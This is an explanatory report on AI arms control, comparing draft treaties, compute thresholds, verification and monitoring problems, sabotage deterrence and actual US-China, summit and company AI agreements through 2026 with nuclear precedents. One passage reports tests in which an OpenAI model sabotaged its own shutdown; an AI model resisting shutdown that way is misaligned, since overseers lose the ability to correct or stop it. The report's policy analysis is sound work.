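The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental work. Its main compute threshold is 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the amount used for some leading models that year. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
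|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, on site |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

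Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, governments would have 120 days to find and register all the larger groups of chips on their territory. They would then update the register every 90 days and give notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the data exchanges under START I and the warship inventories of the 1922 Washington naval treaty. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to such a rule, not that the rule will work.

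An Executive Council would run the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. Each could also veto the technical staff's decisions. Other states could join the treaty and accept its limits and inspections, but they could not vote unless the council admitted them.

This arrangement limits the most difficult bargaining to two governments and avoids a ratification rule like the one that has kept the comprehensive nuclear test ban from taking effect. But countries such as France and India would have to obey limits that the United States and China could change without them. China made much the same complaint about the 1963 test ban. The veto could also cause trouble between the two leaders, because the council has to approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Taken by itself, the article on the council's powers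 would let either government block an inspection of its own territory.

Taiwan is a special problem for an AI treaty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a useful precedent in Taiwan's nuclear inspections, which it accepts under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan could accept inspections of its chip factories under a similar agreement.

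The draft is much stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty with countries that refuse to join. An American pause might gain only about six months, and a joint pause with China perhaps a couple of years, so members would deny outsiders chips and chip-making equipment and, if necessary, impose sanctions. If these measures failed, members could take other steps to disrupt a dangerous project. The nuclear treaty has survived with India, Israel and Pakistan outside it, but Scher and colleagues think that a single state building superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

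The proposals would also ban some research, because models trained just below a fixed computation limit would otherwise keep getting better. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would help enforce the ban, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The nearest nuclear precedent is the research monopoly in the Baruch Plan, which no government ever tried.

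Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than six years to exceed the highest limit, so inspectors could concentrate on enormous facilities. But companies could legally train models with a thousand times as much computation as the strictest limit allows. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so negotiators would have to choose between a limit they could check and a lower one they had more reason to think safe.

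### Rewards for members and threats of sabotage

Some plans borrow more directly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty by rewarding states for their restraint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes access to advanced chips as the reward. An International AI Agency would check whether each country regulated its leading developers properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import the best chips. Companies could still train new models if their governments kept the risks under control.

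Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of export-controlled nuclear-related good, but many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. The plan also assumes that only the richest companies and states will soon be able to afford training. That looks less certain in 2026, now that smaller Chinese developers have come close to the leaders with far less computing power. The reward is also worth less to China as it learns to make its own chips.

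Hatz describes two plans. Under "Chips for Peace", proposed by Cullen O'Keefe, members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep essential inputs from countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", under which a limited group of states could have advanced AI but would have to follow rules on its use and share the gains. Both plans would divide states into those with advanced AI and those without it. Non-nuclear states accepted a similar division in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in return for a promise of disarmament talks, and many have resented it since. Countries might reasonably want a firmer promise in return for giving up advanced AI.

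A third approach replaces the treaty with the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals would attack its data centres or other essential equipment. No state would try, because each would expect this response. States would not have to agree on membership or ratios, which is a considerable advantage when many are involved.

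The name is a little misleading, because Cold War deterrence discouraged each side from using weapons it already had, whereas this threat is meant to stop a state from building something. The threat is closer to the American plans in 1963 and 1964 to stop China from getting the bomb, and it would raise the same doubts, that an attack might miss some targets and that the state could rebuild. A state that threatened sabotage today would have to know which data centres mattered and when to act, and no attack could recall a model its developer had already published.

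Sabotage and treaties could also support each other. Scher and colleagues propose moving chips into a few monitored facilities, partly because other states could then disable them more easily if a member broke its promise. Governments might resist this because other states could use a list of those facilities to choose targets.

### Missile silos and data centres

Daley draws on two tests by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that help explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, a state can pass off banned military work as civilian, and inspectors need much more access. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. If it is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

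| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Missile silos: two-party limits from 1972 | Warships: limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Plants that make nuclear fuel: detailed inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: three failed attempts at talks, 1978–1989 |

Missile silos pass both tests. They look nothing like the launch pads of civilian rockets, and counting them reveals little about a country's tanks or factories. Missiles were harder to identify in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. An American satellite photograph of a rocket might not show what the rocket was for. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. Along with better satellites, these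 changes help explain why a freeze that was impossible in 1964 was possible in 1972.

Large data centres pass only part of the first test. An outsider can usually recognise one from its cooling equipment and power supply, but cannot tell what its chips are doing. The owner can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, train a medical model or train a cyberweapon, and can switch between these tasks without changing the building.

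A compute threshold avoids some of this difficulty, because inspectors need to find out only how many operations were used to train a model, not what the model is for. SALT II used a similar shortcut in its rule for counting multiple-warhead launchers.

The second test is harder for data centres. Daley points out that a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Someone checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a company organises its most valuable work. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk somewhat by keeping AI chips apart from most other computers, much as START I kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. But secret and ordinary work could still run on the same AI chips.

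Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fail both tests, and suggest that governments limit how they use such technologies instead of what they have. Rules on use would require less inspection, but other states could respond only after a violation. That may be tolerable when a drone strays across a border, but it would not help against a model that its developer could not control.

### Better monitoring can mean better spying

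New monitoring technology can make inspections more acceptable by replacing foreign inspectors with sensors, but Daley argues that it can also make them less acceptable. The argument starts from a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body check the records. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

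Even brief records could reveal a lot about a laboratory's work. A series of reports would show how often it ran large experiments, and gaps in chip use would show how reliable its equipment was. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity data to work out when the next model was due. It could also store the records and reanalyse them years later with better AI. By contrast, a New START inspector who counted the covered objects on a missile in 2012 left with only a number, and later computers could extract little more from it.

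Daley thinks the fear of spying would reinforce itself. A government that feared spying would hand over less data, leaving more doubt about whether it was complying. The agreement's opponents in the other country would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would require more access and so increase the fear of spying.

In Coe and Vaynman's model of the transparency–security trade-off, better analysis would make monitoring easier by reducing the openness needed to catch cheating, but harder by reducing the openness a state can safely allow. Daley does not show which effect would be larger, and so warns that monitoring could fail without proving that it will.

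Daley proposes "filterability" as one remedy, which means designing each check to show whether a government is complying and reveal as little else as possible. The inspected government would be able to confirm what the inspectors had collected and kept. The light on a warhead inspector's sealed box works in much this way. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could resist a determined government. Daley also recommends testing the equipment jointly before negotiations begin. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

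Daley uses two countries to keep the argument simple, but acknowledges that a real agreement would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services. Each new member with access to the records could use them to spy, and some might share what they learned. A neutral inspectorate could limit this risk by giving members its conclusions but not the data.

Past treaties with many members have often used inspectors from an international institution. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Many-party treaties used such inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties, which relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. The international institutions also relied much more on cameras, seals and other remote equipment, which would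 suit the continuous monitoring of chips.

More parties could also weaken the protection of satellites and other national technical means of verification. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with them come from two-party treaties. The named examples are all American-Soviet, so the pattern may have more to do with those two countries than with the number of parties. An AI treaty among several states could include such a clause, but its drafters would have no many-party example in these data to copy.

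Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate in which unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. States rarely make such accusations when the suspect has a powerful ally. The inspectorate would be difficult to staff because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

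### When an outsider catches up

Members of an AI treaty would also need a way out, because a country that never signed might overtake them. Finke proposes a five-year agreement among China and the members of NATO. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions developers had to meet before the members raised the limit on training. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

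A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke based the notice period on the shortest time in which an outsider with enough chips could build a data centre. START I and the ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and the Washington naval treaty two years.

Four months would be enough only if the members noticed the construction at once. If they noticed it after two months, they could not resume training until month six, but the outsider could have started in month four. Tracking chip sales would give them earlier warning, and a shorter notice period would let them respond sooner. But a shorter period would also make it easier for a member to leave for its own advantage and blame an outsider. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if outsiders had no realistic chance of catching up.

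A pause could become less stable even if no outsider appeared. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and there would be less to learn as the gap closed.

Now suppose that both agree to stop. Neither trains better models, but both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower then cheats, it catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted:

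| When the follower starts to cheat | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

The leader has less and less time to notice and respond, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. In Gan's example, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The agreement could last about 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would never be worth signing if it cost twice as much.

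The number of months depends on values that Gan had to assume, but the mechanism is plausible. This mechanism is a problem for the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan describes, because the plan has the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. A limit on making new chips would slow the process, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. Limits on missile silos needed no such addition, because a fixed number of silos does not become more useful every six months.

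### Cheating, parity and a decisive lead

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all AI arms control agreements. They argue that nuclear treaties worked by counting weapons and capping their number, and that AI is not a weapon that anyone can count. The same model can draft contracts or help a hacker, and an inspector could not tell which by examining the machines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours arms control but acknowledges much the same problem. Nuclear inspectors had a detector that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off, but no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

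Supporters of a treaty can reply that inspectors would count chips and operations instead of examining software. That helps with the practical problem of inspection, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a company could obey the limit and still have a dangerous model. Some models also perform better when they are given more computation to answer a question, with no further training. Daley defends limits based on training as a useful early warning for the next few years, but not as a permanent measure of danger.

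Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat on a treaty while American courts make American companies obey it, and they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record. They would rather deny China advanced chips, but their own evidence shows that this is hard. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over an alleged scheme to disguise where servers with restricted chips were going, and at least 11 Chinese entities sought to use such chips through cloud services. If governments cannot track chips well enough to enforce a treaty, they will also struggle to keep chips from China. Washington can attempt denial without Beijing's consent and without admitting inspectors, but denial does nothing to restrain American companies.

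The possibility of a decisive AI lead is a more serious problem for the nuclear comparison. By the 1970s neither superpower could escape retaliation by adding a few hundred warheads, so each could accept rough parity. An AI lead might be different if it let one country keep pulling ahead or disable its rival's defences. Daley accepts that a government expecting a lasting advantage would have little reason to warn its rivals. The nuclear record fits this view, since Washington and Moscow first limited their missiles only after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

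Parity made limits easier for nuclear powers to accept, but it might not make an AI agreement stable, because it could leave each side less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

A decisive lead would also raise the standard that verification has to meet. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a violation in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but an attempt would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that feared permanent defeat would be unlikely to accept that risk. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, and neither side would gain enough from the agreement to justify the expense. The objection is weaker if a brief lead has little value. In Gan's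 model, the follower overtakes the paused leader but still does not reach the most advanced level of AI first.

Scher and colleagues give a different reply that does not depend on parity. They argue that if nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else, so even the leader gains from a ban. Dodge and Hochberg accept part of this premise. They describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown, and they consider it very important to control the spread of the most advanced systems. They still want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible, because they think China would never keep an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to stop.

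## Agreements on AI so far among governments and companies

Governments and companies have signed nothing as strict as these draft treaties. Between November 2023 and December 2026, they issued joint statements, made voluntary commitments and planned more talks. To compare these agreements, it helps to ask who made the promise, what it limits, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and who has not joined.

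### Washington and Beijing

The first substantive AI agreement between the United States and China concerned nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting. Neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave up much by agreeing. The agreement also did not cover earlier steps, such as detecting an attack, where militaries are more likely to use AI. An officer who has ten minutes to respond and only a computer's warning to go on is formally in control but may have little choice. The promise would also be hard to verify, because launch procedures are secret and software is easy to change.

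Trump and Xi took up AI again in 2026. Neither government explicitly mentioned technology in its account of their May summit in Beijing, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that officials held an AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks. Including AI in trade talks ties it to disputes over tariffs and chips. China might drop the dialogue over a trade quarrel, as it dropped nuclear talks because of arms sales to Taiwan.

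Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced two commitments on AI: a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both appear in the seventh item of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The White House's fact sheet contains the same two commitments, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

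The table compares the two governments' accounts of the September and November meetings. The Chinese column relies on the September list and the official readout from Shenzhen.

| Point | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" (September) | Not mentioned; the text uses "AI" | Agreed |
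| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Not mentioned | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI (November) | Not mentioned | Trump, in an interview |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Only a general call by Xi for human control of AI | Bessent, in an interview |

Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use it. Seven weeks after the announcement, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

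The June 1963 agreement that set up the Washington–Moscow hotline was much more specific. It set out the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. The link, a teleprinter line rather than a telephone, was working within about ten weeks.

An AI channel would also be harder to use well. A missile launched by accident in 1963 would have belonged to a government, but an AI accident would probably start inside a company. The company would have to notice the problem and tell its government before the government could warn anyone. A warning could also reveal a weakness. If an American model had helped someone break into a power grid, a useful alert might show China how to do the same.

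Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as the three-way meeting with Putin that produced a promise of talks on nuclear risks. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the AI dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's remarks after the summit describe such an exchange, though officials may have held one in private.

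Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not defined "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that Trump spoke against strong regulation the same day. Xi had also called for safeguards in September, while Trump had resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

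The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it in two ways to CNBC on 20 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

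Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese readout, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but presents this as his own view. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Bessent's account is one American official's description of a conversation, so it deserves less weight than the September commitments, which both governments put in writing. It could still be accurate, since China had accepted a narrower version of the idea in 2024.

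Neither side offered to slow its own developers. On the day of the meeting, a new American rule tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to carry out its promises step by step to keep some leverage. If he is right, a vague dialogue suits Beijing. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, after the September summit, analysts said working groups can stop problems from escalating even without a breakthrough.

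### Summits and the United Nations

Broader talks began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Later summits have attracted more countries but focused less on catastrophic risk.

| Summit | Who backed the text | Main content | Notable absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, so governments should study the risk together | Russia |
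| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | A plan to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Voluntary cooperation on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems | Few large powers |

Ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for risk thresholds by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. Britain declined to sign it, partly because it thought the statement said too little about national security. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which required very little of them. Adding countries may have weakened the texts, but the host governments also had different priorities. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted wider access to the technology.

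The summits had some practical results. Several governments set up institutes to test AI models, and an international group of experts began publishing regular reports on AI risks.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research on non-military AI, but it cannot inspect companies or give governments orders. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American official had already told the UN that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI. The panel could still help negotiators, who would need some agreed view of which capabilities are dangerous. But it would be hard to build an agreement on the panel's findings if the United States, which has the leading developers, ignored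 them.

A separate series of summits deals with military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a text that included the principle of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse the text, though Xi accepted the same principle with Biden in Lima two months later. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China signed.

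### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at first and 20 eventually. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

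That last promise is the closest these texts come to a limit. But each company chooses its own threshold, runs or arranges its own tests, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one released a model that the other considered intolerable.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks of this kind. All 12 were among the 20 companies that had signed in Seoul. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, were not on METR's list. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the Chinese developers closest to the frontier, had not signed. According to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, DeepSeek was among 17 Chinese companies that made a separate set of promises in December 2024.

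The most public complaint was about Google, which released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published safety information about it only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which include being open about testing. Google said it was keeping them. Nobody was responsible for settling the dispute, and Google faced only bad publicity. The commitments have still helped, because a company that has published its thresholds is easier to criticise for ignoring them.

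### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their restraint conditional on what others do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. This central commitment did not depend on what competitors did. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped it. Under the new policy, the company would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to make such a commitment alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

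OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allows it to relax some safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that it might adopt certain protections only if others did too. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival qualified, and it has continued to compete.

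These written policies mostly explain when a company may take fewer precautions because others are careless. Promises of more restraint if others also hold back are rarer and vaguer. In Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused. He answered, "I think so." He was giving an opinion, without a date or procedure, and it has not led to a joint pause.

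Conditional promises are a reasonable answer to the fear of slowing down alone, but they get weaker as the number of companies grows, because one unwilling company releases all the others from their promises. Even if every company were willing, they might all keep going while each waited for proof that the others had stopped. American competition law also makes it risky for rivals to agree among themselves to hold back a product. A government could help with both problems by bringing the companies together and checking what they did.

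### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

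The outside auditors are the most important part, because the Seoul commitments left companies largely to judge themselves. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are ready, so at first the auditors may not know what to check against. Auditors may also be reluctant to fail a company that pays them. Neither the safety teams nor the auditors would stop a company from training a larger model.

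Sixteen companies eventually signed the voluntary AI commitments that the Biden White House launched in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent overall, but only 17 per cent for protecting model weights from theft. These scores are a fair measure of what an outsider could confirm, but they probably understate what the companies did, since companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security.

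The new accord may have more force than its voluntary status suggests, because the government that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June could also pressure a company that missed a deadline. However, that power does not extend abroad, and the accord includes no Chinese developers.

### Beside the hotline and SALT I

| Agreement | Who made the promise | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach | Who is missing |
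|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union | Nothing | Operators, with test messages | Nothing specified | Britain and France, which set up their own links to Moscow by 1967 |
| SALT I, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers and missile defences | Each side's satellites | Private talks, then possible withdrawal | Britain, France, China |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | AI control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nobody | Nothing specified | The other seven nuclear-armed states |
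| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing specified | Companies and all other governments |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Perhaps AI in major military operations | Nobody | Nothing specified | All other military powers |
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | 28 to more than 80 countries | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing specified | Varies by summit |
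| UN panel and dialogue | UN members | Nothing | The panel reviews research, not compliance | Nothing specified | Military AI |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Models above each company's own risk threshold | Mostly the companies | Bad publicity | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies with deadlines | Internal safety practices | Auditors the companies hire | Perhaps government pressure | Chinese developers |

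AI agreements so far partly resemble nuclear ones, with narrow steps between two rivals and broad but weak texts among many countries. The incident channel resembles the hotline, though it is less developed, and the summit declarations resemble the statements of the five recognised nuclear powers. But the United States and China have no AI equivalent of SALT I, as they have not agreed on any numerical limit or any way to verify one.

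It is hard to blame weak AI agreements on the number of countries involved. The Lima statement, which had two parties, is no easier to verify than the Bletchley declaration, which had 28 countries and the EU. Broad agreements do not have to be weak, since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has many members and real inspections. Changes of government seem to have mattered more. The United States signed at Bletchley under Biden and refused to sign in Paris under Trump.

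China's behaviour in late 2024 is the best evidence that two parties agree more easily than many. China declined to endorse a text with 61 backers that called for human control of nuclear weapons, but accepted the same principle two months later in a joint statement with the United States. However, the longer text covered many other military uses of AI, and China may have objected to one of those. It may also have wanted a result from Xi's last meeting with Biden. This is a single case, and the promise required China to give up almost nothing.

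The record of AI agreements is also only three years old, counting from Bletchley. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline 18 years after the first use of nuclear weapons, and only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. SALT I followed almost nine years later. In late 1948, three years after Hiroshima, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission had declared an impasse, and an observer would have had little reason to expect either agreement.
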